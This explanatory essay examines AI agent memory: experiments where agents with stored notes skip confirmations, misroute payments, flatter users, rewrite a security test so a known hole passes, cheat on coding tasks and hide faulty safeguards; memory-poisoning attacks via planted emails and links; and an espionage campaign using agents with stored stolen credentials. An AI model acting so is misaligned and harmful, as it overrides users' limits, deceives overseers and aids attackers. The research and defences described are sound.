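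Both studies gave agents histories likely to mislead them. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides the more worrying evidence, because it tested newer models and let them write their own notes after harmless conversations. In one test, a user asked for a small coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The software then loaded the agent's note into a new session with a much riskier task, where the agent would have found a reason to stop if it had looked around first. In one case, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

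The table gives some of the results for different versions of Anthropic's Claude.

| Earlier session | Later behaviour | Version | Without memory | With its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User told the agent to stop asking for confirmation | Took a high-stakes everyday action without checking | Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 79% |
| Same | Same | Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 58% |
| Distressed user asked for kindness | Preferred the user's poem to a better one | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
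| User complained about feedback that had let errors through | Claimed to find flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
| Agent correctly updated outdated software tests | Cheated on coding tasks that it couldn't pass honestly | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| Same | Same | Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

The notes made agents skip even safety checks that they could have run without bothering anyone, so the user's instruction to stop asking is only a partial defense of the agent that acted without checking. The cheating is harder to excuse. In a related experiment, agents found a permission check that wrongly gave unknown users administrator rights. Agents with notes often rewrote the test so that this known security hole passed. Agents without memory never did this in 15 attempts.

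Liang and colleagues explain the failures by a loss of scope. Suppose that acting without asking is right in one situation, c₀, and harmful everywhere else. The agent can write either of two notes:

m_full = (act, c₀)

m_gist = (act, ·)

The first keeps the condition, so an agent that follows it exactly does no harm. The second drops the condition, so an agent that follows it does harm whenever the new situation x differs from the old one, c₀, and its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(x ≠ c₀). The robot in the neighbour's kitchen makes the same mistake, since it remembers the action but not the permission that made it acceptable. In the experiments, 93% of 599 notes about confirmation were broader than what the user had said.

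Agents can also apply an accurate memory too widely. When the researchers supplied the original conversation word for word, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases, depending on the task. These rates aren't forecasts, because the researchers designed the tasks to expose harm and loaded every note automatically. A real memory system might not have retrieved a note about deleting files when the task was a payment. Encouragingly, Fable 5, the strongest model in the test, barely cheated more with notes than without, but its notes still led it to reject about half of the sound arguments it saw.

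Models also flatter users when they have no memories to draw on. *PersistBench* (2026) reports a test of five models on 200 questions that invited flattery. Removing the memories cut flattery substantially, but about 30% of answers still counted as flattering. The model that judged the answers could see the memories in both conditions, so it may have counted some coincidental agreement as flattery.

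### Whether more memory means more risk

An agent may behave worse after a year because it has accumulated memories, or because people are giving it harder tasks. To separate these explanations, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues saved copies of an agent's memory at different stages and asked the agent the same questions with each copy (*Remembering More, Risking More*, 2026). They tested eight memory designs on office work for a medical practice, a university registrar and employees of the energy company Enron, whose real emails are public. In a typical failure, a diabetic patient asked about medication and the agent answered with details from an earlier diabetic patient's records.

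Failures generally became more common as memory grew. In designs that search widely through old material, memory caused violations on about 30% to 50% of the hardest questions in the medical and university tests. In a design that kept only recent messages, the rate stayed between about 10% and 20%, however long the history. Shuffling past events mostly left the trend in place, so what the agent had stored mattered more than its order. Designs that often retrieved summaries also tended to do worse. In one example, a summary merged two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range, and the assistant then promised a third employee £20,000.

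The researchers selected these questions because at least one design had failed on them in a trial, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use. Their measure is also one-sided because it counts cases where the agent failed with memory and succeeded without it, but doesn't subtract cases where memory prevented a failure. However, a separate comparison of total violations also found more with memory, so this omission probably doesn't explain the whole result.

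They found the same trend in OpenClaw and SecLaw, two agents that run on a person's own computer with access to files and passwords. As the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer notes, the agents exposed passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and software, and none of the agents flagged the problem. But the test had only 20 tasks, so GPT-5.4's 10% rate on OpenClaw means two failures.

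### Memory poisoning

Attackers can also exploit an agent's memory by planting false or hostile content in it for the agent to act on later. This is called memory poisoning. The attacker usually doesn't need direct access to the memory. For example, the agent reads an email or a web page that contains an instruction, and the memory software saves the instruction as if it were the user's preference. The agent then retrieves it in a later session.

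*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email which falsely states that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent with memory might leak every invoice from then on, long after the email has left its context, whereas one without memory might leak only one. Microsoft (2026) warns of an even simpler attack, a link that opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. One click is enough because the assistant treats the attacker's text as the user's own request.

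Yang and colleagues planted a single hostile instruction in the first of a series of tasks, then let the agent carry on normally. They tested five widely used memory systems with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. In 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session. After another model refined the wording of the instruction, the range rose to 30% to 71%. Sometimes the agent obeyed the instruction and saved an account of what it had done, which added a second entry to its memory supporting the same behaviour.

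The memory program mem0, which saves only extracted facts, stored the unrefined instruction in 61% of runs, while the other systems stored it almost every time. Another system kept the full text but usually retrieved only short facts, so the instruction seldom reached the agent. These results fit a finding in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) that agents which write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. The paper also found that existing defences against hidden instructions don't cover attacks through memory.

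The delay makes these attacks hard to catch. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory, which the colleague describes in an article reprinted by the technology site Stuff. They studied four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. A backdoor waits for a particular cue, and slow drift changes the agent a little at a time. Both could pass tests of a single step because the agent seemed normal until a later interaction. Some agents looked more suspicious at first and then less so before the attack took effect. A clean result just after an agent reads a suspicious message is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe. The article gives no success rates, so it can't show how common such attacks would be.

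### Stolen passwords kept between sessions

Memory can also make an agent more dangerous by making it more useful to criminals. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a spying campaign by Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates in computing. They used Claude against roughly fifty organisations, including companies and government agencies. A lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. The system saved lists of targets, stolen credentials, the state of each attack and standing instructions between sessions, so a new session could resume in the middle of the campaign. Each round of scanning added to the stored findings and widened the next round.

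The operators took bulk personal data about students from an education company and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Some of the automated work, including research into security flaws, continued while the operators were away. Anthropic banned their accounts.

This case supports DeChant's warning about agents directed by bad actors, but not his warning about agents with bad goals of their own. People built the system and chose the targets, and the agent kept the stolen credentials because its operators wanted it to. They could presumably have saved the same notes by hand and pasted them into each new session, though this would have taken them time. The report doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of the parallel agents, so it can't show how much harm a ban on stored memory would have prevented.

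### Testing the four principles

DeChant proposes four principles for making memory safer. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories, and users should be able to add and delete them. Developers should store memories in a form that can be detached from the rest of the system. The agent should not be able to edit its memories.

Most current agents do well on interpretability because they write their notes in plain language. For compressed memories, DeChant would accept a system that can summarise them accurately and answer questions such as "what was different this time?" But people who can read a note may still be unable to predict what the agent will do. Liang and colleagues rated how broad a permission each note gave, and the ratings didn't consistently predict unsafe actions, so an inspector would have to test the agent with the note in its context.

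Giving users control over memories is hard. Deletion often misses copies, as the audits of commercial assistants showed. If users can add memories, so can an attacker who passes for the user, which is how the pre-filled links work. An assistant could ask users to confirm each new memory, but frequent requests would probably train people to click yes.

Detachability has clearer value, because notes kept outside the weights are easy to remove, even for a single answer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the retrieved material before the model responds. If the material looks risky, the software can drop some of it or have the model answer without any memory. The monitor caught 97.0% of violations in the medical test and 98.4% in the university test. Its overall scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false, which matters less if a false alarm only makes the answer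 more generic. Detachability would be harder to achieve if future agents learned from experience by changing their weights.

The ban on editing memories causes the most problems. DeChant writes that an agent should not be able to "add, delete, or change its memories", because an agent whose reward depends on its own report could improve its score by changing its memory of what it did. Taken literally, this rules out any agent that keeps its own working notes, such as OpenClaw, which stores its memory in plain text files that the agent reads and writes directly.

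He accepts that something must shape a memory when it is first created, but asks that the agent leave it intact afterwards. Under this looser reading, an agent could write a note once but never revise it. But the notes about confirmation were already too broad when the agents wrote them, and a ban on later editing would prevent agents from correcting such errors. *MemEvoBench* gives an example in which an agent with a tool for correcting its memory notices a misleading entry and answers safely, while the same agent without the tool is misled.

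An agent with working notes can still meet the purpose of the rule. Its software could automatically keep a record that the agent cannot change, and let the agent revise separate notes while saving every earlier version. Overseers could then check the agent's reports against the record. Anything users delete would also have to be removed from the old versions, or the arrangement would defeat the second principle.

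Some evidence also supports letting agents work from the unaltered record when it is short enough. In the tests with faulty safeguards, Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82.3% of cases when it had its own notes and in 0.8% when it had the original transcripts. But when agents had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, transcripts did about as much harm as notes for several models.

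### What wiping removes

A simpler defence is to wipe the memory, which returns the agent to roughly the state its developers tested. In *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, the American research organisation RAND recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once it is no longer needed. The experiments support this advice, since the coding agent that refused 54.4% of harmful requests with its memories had refused nearly all of them without.

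Milder measures recover only part of the loss. When Shao and colleagues told that agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, refusals rose to 66.9%. In the cases with feedback histories, a similar instruction cut harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. Explicit safety guidelines helped in the question-and-answer half of *MemEvoBench* but failed entirely on its multi-step workflows.

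The main objection is that a wipe also removes caution and corrections the agent has learned. It would delete specific information, such as a user's allergy or the instruction never to call a production database, along with DeChant's warning episodes. The agent's general safety training is in its weights, so a wipe doesn't affect it.

Stored lessons can improve an agent's judgement. *Membrane* (2026) describes a filter that blocks harmful requests and keeps a memory of past safety decisions. On two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, adding the memory cut wrongful refusals by more than 40%. The filter blocked almost the same share of harmful requests with the memory (89.7%) as without it (89.5%). Wiping the memory would therefore increase wrongful refusals and barely change how many harmful requests get through.

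Partial forgetting can be worse than keeping everything or forgetting everything. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. Models that relied on stored memory flattered users up to 40% more than models that had the conversation itself in their context. The main cause seemed to be that the memory software saved the user's mistaken belief but discarded the correction. Losing the correction made the agent less truthful, whereas a complete wipe would have removed the mistake too.

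Deleting by age has a similar weakness. *MemRiskBench* (2026), which tested fairly small models, found that keeping only recent memories worked worse than no filtering at all. The office-work study found that agents with short memories stayed comparatively safe, but it counted only harm caused by something in memory. It couldn't detect harm caused by forgetting a prohibition, whereas *MemRiskBench* includes tests of whether an agent still obeys an earlier "do not" instruction.

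Wiping an agent's memory may leave it more exposed to the next attack. When Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before planting a hostile instruction, the instruction affected a smaller share of later tasks in all five systems, because it had to compete with other memories. It had no later effect in one system, but in another it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. Wiping the memory would certainly have removed the instruction.

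The harm from forgetting therefore depends on whether the memory permits or forbids something. If a permission expires, the agent has to ask again, which takes a few seconds, but an expired prohibition may lead it to do something the user ruled out, which could be as serious as deleting a database. A sensible policy would let permissions lapse quickly, keep prohibitions until the user withdraws them, and record the situation each prohibition applies to. The software would need to tell the two apart, and people often express both in the same sentence, as when a user tells an agent to go ahead with the clean-up but leave the payroll files alone.

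## The case that forgetting makes AI less useful

An agent that forgets a prohibition can cause a disaster, but forgetting more often causes smaller problems. People have to repeat themselves, correct the same mistake again or restart a long job. Those who care most about usefulness think these problems are serious enough to make an agent without memory hardly worth having.

Frazier and Joseph make this case by comparing an AI agent to a human executive assistant. They imagine a manager who has worked with the same assistant for years. The assistant orders coffee at the right moment, can recite the manager's social security number and knows that the manager prefers aisle seats. Nobody asked the assistant to learn any of this. Then the manager gets a better job offer but can't bring the assistant along. The manager thinks this is a minor problem until the assistant sends a reminder about a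 podcast that the chief executive mentioned a few days earlier, which the manager had forgotten. The manager then realises that keeping the assistant would be worth a lot of money.

The podcast is a difficult case for data minimisation because nobody had a purpose for writing it down when the chief executive mentioned it. An agent that had read someone's email and card statements for decades would hold thousands of such details, and neither the user nor the developer could have said in advance which ones would be useful.

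People can also lose an agent's memory against their wishes when they change provider. Frazier and Joseph compare this to a new satnav that imports every street its owner has driven but none of the saved routes. Companies may refuse to hand over memories, arguing that the inferences in them are proprietary. The old agent could brief the new one, answering thousands of questions if necessary, although a company could train its agent to do this badly. Privacy advocates also have a reason to want portable memories, because users may stay with a company that handles memories carelessly if leaving would mean losing them.

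### Remembering by default or asking each time

The peanut allergy is Frazier and Joseph's strongest example because the forgetting injures someone. By the time the woman ordered lunch, she had forgotten her request, so she had no reason to warn the agent.

The example supports memory less clearly if the agent still had the fact but didn't look it up, because keeping more information might have made the allergy even harder to find.

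Frazier and Joseph use the case to compare two defaults. An agent that remembers by default keeps whatever the user types and whatever it sees in connected apps or can infer. It would be very capable, but it might act on a habit that the user wants to break. In their example, the user goes to the pub after more than three hours of meetings. The agent notices this and starts booking a table on busy days, although the user is trying to drink less.

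An agent that starts from selective amnesia keeps only what the user approves. At the extreme, it would ask after every prompt which facts to store, for how long and for what purposes. Frazier and Joseph expect people to find this so tedious that they either abandon the agent or approve everything, as many do with cookie notices. If they approve everything, the agent remembers as much as one that stores everything by default, and they still have to answer the questions. Mayer-Schönberger's expiry dates face the same objection.

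The burden of asking permission depends on how often the agent asks. In the donated ChatGPT histories, the system had saved about 32 memories for each participant who had any, over at least 90 days. Asking before saving each one would have meant at most about one question every three days, which many people would accept. But the mem0 run described earlier produced roughly one entry for every three turns of conversation, and few people would answer that many questions. A developer who wants to ask permission therefore has to build an agent that saves fewer memories.

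Companies can also set different defaults for different subjects. In August 2026, *Memory That Follows You Around* (claudenews, 2026) commented on a CNET report that Anthropic had turned memory on by default for Claude. Claude would store some sensitive topics only if users allowed it, and would not store others, such as government ID numbers and immigration status. This removes most of the questions. But health is among the most sensitive subjects, so an assistant that skips sensitive facts by default could miss the allergy.

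### What memory adds to long tasks

An agent that runs a hundred web searches can fill its context with old results before it finishes the job. In September 2025, Anthropic released two tools to deal with this: context editing, which clears old tool results, and a memory tool, which lets Claude save files and read them later.

Anthropic tested the tools on its own set of complex, multi-step search tasks. According to its *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, using both tools improved performance by 39% over the baseline, and context editing alone improved it by 29%. In a separate test with 100 turns of web searching, context editing let agents finish jobs that would otherwise have failed because they ran out of context, and cut their token use by 84%.

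Most of the 39% gain came from deletion, so the figure is weaker evidence for memory than it looks. If both percentages use the same baseline, adding the memory tool to context editing improved performance by about another 8% (1.39 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.08). Anthropic gave no underlying scores and no result for the memory tool alone, so the tool might have helped more without context editing.

Context editing is a kind of forgetting, but one that loses little, because the agent can usually repeat a search if it needs the result again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes the developer's task as getting the most use from the tokens in the context, given the model's limits. Removing an old search result makes room for something more useful. The memory tool also lets the agent save its main findings before the software clears the pages they came from.

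### Learning from mistakes

An agent that forgets its mistakes between sessions is likely to repeat them. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes newer experiments that test whether models can learn from their own notes. One used Continual Learning Bench, in which Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each question, Claude sees the correct answer and can write a note. Each question starts a new session, so only the notes carry over.

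A model can use this arrangement to work out why it failed, test its explanation and write a rule for next time. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the experiments, Sonnet 4.6 only made guesses, which it left untested and scattered across many files. Opus 5 was the first model to complete the process. Most of its entries contained a rule, the reason for trusting it and warnings about traps.

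The notes helped only if the model read them. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while the later Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses, its score nearly doubled. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports scores of 0.364 before and 0.641 after, presumably for this comparison.

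The experiment also shows that a sensible-sounding rule about what to discard can fail. When the researchers told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only their failures, both models lost most of the benefit of memory. A confirmed answer is also worth keeping, because it saves the model from working it out again.

This test suits memory unusually well because all the questions concern one database and someone always supplies the right answer. Users rarely give an assistant such reliable feedback. The newest models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, also gained slightly less from their notes than Opus 5 did. They scored slightly higher than Opus 5 without memory and about the same with it.

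### Why summaries need their originals

An agent's notes may be wrong, and correcting them requires another record of what happened. Anthropic uses a process called dreaming, in which a model reviews its notes between sessions and compares them with the transcripts. Its researchers tried this while Claude was playing *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game in which the player must find a way across a large map.

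Claude had to cross a mountain from west to east and was using a nearby building as a landmark. It wrongly noted that the building was on the east side, so it concluded that it had already crossed. It then fell down a one-way ledge, back to the road it had come from. With the wrong note in its memory, it did this three times, retreated to an earlier town and never reached the next city. When the researchers ran the dreaming process on the same notes, Claude found the error in the transcripts and rewrote the note. It then crossed the mountain and reached the city.

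This is a single example from a game, but it shows a drawback of deleting transcripts early. Without them, Claude could have checked its note only against the game itself, which it had already misread. If an agent's software relies on old transcripts to correct its notes, a short retention window would make the agent less useful as well as harder to inspect.

Summaries can also be accurate and still leave out too much. In another experiment, Claude built a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 internal documents of a software company that Anthropic had bought. The researchers then asked 25 questions about the documents. Claude met 48% of the marking criteria with the best version of the wiki alone, 53% by searching the original documents and 61% with both. Deleting the originals and keeping only the wiki would have lowered the score by 13 percentage points.

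In a simulated company takeover, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's work. A briefing based on the table covered only 41 of the 57 facts the graders wanted. The researchers then had Claude revise its own instructions for building the wiki, so that a single agent wrote each contract's page and quoted the terms word for word. Lorica reports that the new version captured all 57 facts.

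### When keeping everything does worse

The main reply to the usefulness argument is that an agent can work better if it forgets the right things. Zidi Xiong, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on three agents, which handled electronic health records, driving and network security. *Smarter Memories, Stronger Agents*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, explains that when a new task resembled a stored one, the agents tended to produce output similar to the stored output, whether or not it was good. Bad outputs therefore led to more bad outputs, which the agents then stored.

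Agents that saved every task did worse than agents that added nothing to their memory. Saving only the work that passed a strict check improved performance by 10% on average. The best results came from also deleting memories that had repeatedly led to poor output.

This method needs some way to judge the output, which many everyday tasks lack. But it avoids the danger of deleting whatever an agent seldom uses. The peanut allergy might go unused for months, and a rule that deletes unused memories might remove it, but this method would keep it because it would never build up a record of bad results.

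A memory can also become false after an agent saves it. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test called TEPA in which the facts changed after agents had learned them. An agent that only added memories scored 0.21, one with no memory scored 0.31, and one that retired outdated memories scored 0.95. Bronsdon labels this version of the test "full-reversal", which suggests an extreme case, and a company that sells agent memory sponsors the newsletter. Even so, the test shows that an agent with outdated memories can do worse than one with no memory.

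Outdated instructions are particularly hard to notice. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to fetch only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material on AI in education then began to appear as preprints and company white papers. The tool left these out for months without reporting an error, because it was doing what Illingworth had asked. This is a problem for any policy of keeping restrictions until the user withdraws them, since the user has to remember that they exist. The software could instead occasionally show users their old restrictions and ask whether they still apply.

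Forgetting some stored information makes little difference. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, writes that letting coding agents search transcripts of their earlier sessions brought "zero performance benefit" on software tasks, provided they had other kinds of context. The result was unwelcome, since theahura's company had built a product on the opposite assumption. One likely reason is that the lasting results of a coding session are already in the code and its documentation. But when an assistant helps someone through a divorce, the transcripts may be the only record of the details.

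### Nine files against 413

The best-known example in favour of forgetting also comes from *Pokémon Red*. Anthropic gave two models a notes folder each and compared the folders after about 10,000 steps. One model had written 413 files and won one badge, the game's marker of progress, while the other had nine files and four badges.

机器之心 reports that the player with 413 files was Sonnet 3.7, while the player with nine files and a short index was the much newer Fable 5. A stronger model would probably have won more badges with any set of notes, so the comparison doesn't show that keeping fewer files caused the better play. Giving Sonnet 3.7 a small, well-chosen set of notes, or making Fable 5 record everything, would have been more informative. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *a year late claude finally beats pokemon* also points out that the game is too long and expensive to be a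 rigorous benchmark, and that the software around the model has changed between public attempts.

The notes each model wrote are better evidence than the number of badges. Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met, spread over 225 folders. These records went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its effort searching them. At around 10,000 steps it started its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and did nothing in the game.

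Fable 5 mostly wrote down information it would not see again in the game. It left out the player's money and position, which are displayed on the screen, and kept plans, routes and rules it had tested. For example, after failing seven times to catch an easy creature, it noted that changing the rhythm of its button presses had worked. Without the note, it would have had to rediscover this.

Selecting what to keep is therefore useful, but the model must be able to judge what it will need. Sonnet 3.7 might have done even worse if told to throw away most of its notes, since it could easily have discarded the wrong ones.

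### Testing rules for deletion

Developers can also leave the choice to a fixed rule. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, designed six such rules and a benchmark to compare them. Each memory i has a size wᵢ in tokens, and the agent has a total budget B. Whenever the sum of the sizes exceeds B, the rule has to delete or shorten something. The more elaborate rules rank memories by

score = (U − λs) / w

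where U is the memory's estimated usefulness, s is how sensitive it is, and λ sets how heavily privacy counts. A large, sensitive and rarely useful memory goes first.

Alqithami ran simulations in which 15 agents held conversations and worked on shared projects, with budgets from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The overall score weights coherent conversation and completed goals at 25% each, correct statements about people at 20%, and privacy and low running cost at 15% each. The results cover five of the six rules, omitting the one that replaces groups of related memories with summaries.

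| Rule | What it deletes first | Overall score | Coherence | Goals completed | Privacy | Cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drop | Anything, at random | 0.635 | 0.667 | 7.8% | 0.722 | 0.935 |
| First in, first out | The oldest memories | 0.602 | 0.529 | 6.1% | 0.752 | 0.941 |
| Priority decay | The lowest-scoring memories | 0.601 | 0.604 | 7.1% | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| Least recently used | Memories unused for longest | 0.590 | 0.501 | 5.8% | 0.780 | 0.887 |
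| Hybrid | Stale memories, then a mix of summarising and scoring | 0.589 | 0.590 | 6.9% | 0.768 | 0.730 |

According to the abstract, the hybrid rule performed best, with a score of about 0.911. In the detailed results, however, it came last with 0.589, and random deletion came first. Applying the stated weights to the separate measures also gives 0.589, so the lower figure is more reliable.

This doesn't mean developers should delete memories at random. About two-thirds of random deletion's lead over the hybrid rule comes from being cheaper to run. The measure of correct statements about people also counts only the statements an agent makes, so an agent that rarely mentions anyone can get a perfect score. Under every rule, the agents completed at most 7.8% of their goals. Alqithami's explanation is that losing a single prerequisite can ruin a whole plan, which supports the argument that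 long tasks need memory.

The privacy scores did not differ significantly between the rules, and increasing the budget sixteenfold did not significantly change any of the measures. The agents could read only a small part of their memory at a time, however much they stored, so these results don't show that memory is worthless. The benchmark also compares only ways of forgetting, with no agent that keeps everything, so it can't show whether forgetting is better than remembering.

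A rule based on age or disuse makes an assumption about how memories lose their value. Alqithami shows that deleting the least recently used memory is close to the best choice if usefulness decays exponentially:

U(S) = Σ vᵢ e^(−λ·ageᵢ)

Here S is the set of memories kept, vᵢ is the initial value of a memory, ageᵢ is the time since the agent last used it, and λ is the rate of decay. A lunch order from last spring fits this pattern of decay well. An allergy doesn't, because it is as important after a year as on the first day, so the software would need a way to set its rate of decay close to zero.

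Researchers at China Mobile tried selective forgetting on real data from the company's customer service assistant. In *FSFM*, they report that removing repetitive, outdated and dangerous content improved the ratio of useful to useless material by 29.2%. They also count it as a success that the system kept "more than 70%" of high-value business content, though it may therefore have lost nearly 30%. That loss may be tolerable in a marketing tool, but it would be a serious fault in an assistant that tracks someone's medication.

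### Boyle's argument for a forgetful machine

In *Why AI must learn to forget*, the philosopher Ali Boyle says she would build forgetting into AI even if perfect memory were available. She begins with the ordinary view that forgetting is a defect. It inconveniences other people and can suggest that they didn't matter to us. It also looks like a mental failure, since we expect memory to store information and supply it when we need it. Computers do this reliably, so it seems odd to design one that forgets.

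Boyle replies that infallible memory is probably out of reach for machines, as it is for people, because a finite system can't store and process everything. A machine that did achieve it would lose the benefits of forgetting, which helps memory work properly and helps people get along. Boyle concludes that an AI that never forgot would be cognitively inefficient and socially dangerous.

Some experiments on machine learning support the claim about efficiency. Yueyang Liu and colleagues trained systems on a changing series of tasks and let them keep either a million past examples or only 1,000. Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?* reports that the small memory did just as well as the large one on tasks that never came back. Under tighter limits on computing power, systems with large memories became worse at learning new things. A third system, which the researchers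 wiped periodically, could keep up on recurring tasks if each lasted long enough for it to relearn them. These systems learned by changing their weights, so the results may not apply to an agent that keeps notes in files.

That difference weakens Boyle's argument as it applies to such agents. A person can't choose to put a memory away and get it back later, but a computer can keep a file on a disk for years without loading it into the context. The limit on what an agent can process at once is a reason to read selectively, but much less of a reason to destroy the rest. Still, selecting the right memories is difficult. Lorica describes an agent that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked six memories before it saw each task. The right rule was available on 154 occasions but was among the six on only 40 of them.

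The social argument is stronger, because an assistant can be tactless even when its memory is accurate and private. Gonzalez (2026), in *Claude’s memory is like the movie “Memento”, and that’s a good thing*, mentions a friend who wanted Claude to keep a separate memory for each project. The friend wanted to stop a machine from reminding him of something he had written years ago in a completely different context, rather than to protect his privacy. The agent that books a table at the pub makes a similar mistake by assuming that someone's past behaviour shows what they want now.

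These cases are irritating rather than dangerous. The greater danger, which worried Mayer-Schönberger, is that complete records make it harder to forgive. But forgetting causes social problems too. Boyle's essay opens with her introducing herself to another philosopher and discovering that they had already had a long conversation over dinner. A discreet reminder from an assistant would have saved her the embarrassment.

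### Which losses matter

Forgetting does little harm when the agent can easily get the information back or is better off without it. Examples include old search results in the context, duplicates, facts already on the screen, and memories that repeatedly lead to bad work. Keeping a preference that the user has since changed makes the agent less useful. Deleting records that the AI never reads doesn't affect its usefulness, unless the software needs them to correct the agent's notes.

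Forgetting does more harm when the information exists nowhere else. Examples include lessons an agent learned by trial and error, steps that the rest of a plan depends on, and the details behind a summary. Most of the information a personal assistant holds about its user is also stored nowhere else, so wiping its memory does more damage than wiping the memory of a coding agent whose work is saved in the code. Removing knowledge from a model's weights may also remove related abilities.

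The worst losses are those the agent doesn't notice. If a coding agent forgets where a file is, it gets an error and looks again, which wastes a few seconds. If an assistant forgets a user's peanut allergy, it gets no error, and the lunch order looks normal. The chance of needing a fact is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can safely forget it.

In some of these cases, a developer can protect people without keeping the deleted information. An assistant could ask everyone about allergies before ordering food, which takes one question and reveals nothing about the woman who deleted the record of hers. It could also warn users who delete a health detail that it will no longer take that detail into account. These measures work for dangers that developers can foresee, such as allergies and medication, but they would not have reminded the manager about the podcast.

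## The case that forgetting weakens oversight

When an AI agent causes harm, someone has to work out whether the fault lies with the model, the user, the developer or an attacker. They need to know what the agent did, what it had read and remembered at the time, and which instructions it had to follow. Forgetting can destroy any of this evidence. People who care most about oversight therefore see deletion as a loss to everyone who may later need the evidence, including the user who asked for the deletion.

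If the record of an agent's actions is gone, an investigator may see the damage but be unable to show that an agent caused it. If the actions are on record but the text the agent had read is not, nobody can tell a bad decision from a sensible one based on false information. Investigators also need the agent's instructions to tell whether deleting 400 files was a disaster or what the agent had been asked to do.

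*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes a company's live database. Investigators have to establish which command ran, which automatic safeguard checked it and whether a person approved it. In another example, a hostile instruction hidden in a document leads to a harmful action several steps later, so investigators have to trace which text influenced each step.

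### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its invoices. On 3 March the agent saves a note that a printing company wants its money sent to a new account. On 10 April it pays the printer's £8,200 invoice into that account, although the invoice lists a different one. Someone deletes the note on 12 April, and on 25 May the printer complains that it hasn't been paid. *Always-On Agents* warns of this kind of error, in which a stored preference silently fills in part of a command.

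The bank can show where the money went, and the invoice shows where it should have gone, but several explanations fit these facts. The model may have misread the invoice, or the office manager may have given it the wrong number. The printer may have changed its account and then changed it back. Or a fraudster may have emailed a false account number that the agent saved as a preference, as in the memory poisoning attacks described earlier. If a fraudster planted the note, the firm should warn its bank and search for other false notes, whereas a slip by the manager only needs correcting.

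Recovering the note would show that the agent's memory probably caused the error, but not where the account number came from. To trace the number, the investigator needs to know who or what wrote the note and what the agent was reading at the time. They also need to know who deleted the note. The manager may have deleted it innocently after spotting the mistake, or a thief with access to the account may have deleted it to hide the fraud.

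Running the agent again wouldn't settle the matter, because without the note it would be working from different information. Even with the same information, it might act differently, since the same inputs need not leave the same traces (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026, *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*).

### What a useful record contains

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes activity logs as one way to learn where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. An activity log records some of an agent's inputs and outputs, including its interactions with outside services and other agents. The paper mentions separate logs for tool use, internal reasoning and memory management. Both the company that runs the agent and the services it contacts can keep logs, so if an agent made a payment through a bank, the bank's log would survive even if the company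 deleted its own.

The table shows what a good set of records would reveal about the payment.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The invoice, the manager's messages and any emails the agent read |
| Tool calls | The payment command, with the amount and account number |
| Version of the memory read | The wording of the note on 10 April |
| History of the memory | Who or what created the note on 3 March and deleted it on 12 April |
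| Instructions and approvals | Whether the agent had to check new accounts with a person, and whether it did |

An agent's own account of its work can't replace records of what it did. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that report the intention and evidence behind each step. Separate software intercepts their tool calls and compares them with the reports. This can expose calls that an agent made up or didn't report.

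Harm may be discovered long after an agent has finished its work, so Chan and colleagues argue that some logs may have to be kept well beyond the agent's lifetime. Investigators may also need to combine the logs of two agents if the second took over the first one's memory. But detailed logs cost more to keep and analyse, and they invade privacy. If an agent does much of a person's shopping, banking and correspondence, its log records much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues would therefore match the detail to the risk, keeping brief summaries for some agents and full records for those in dangerous settings.

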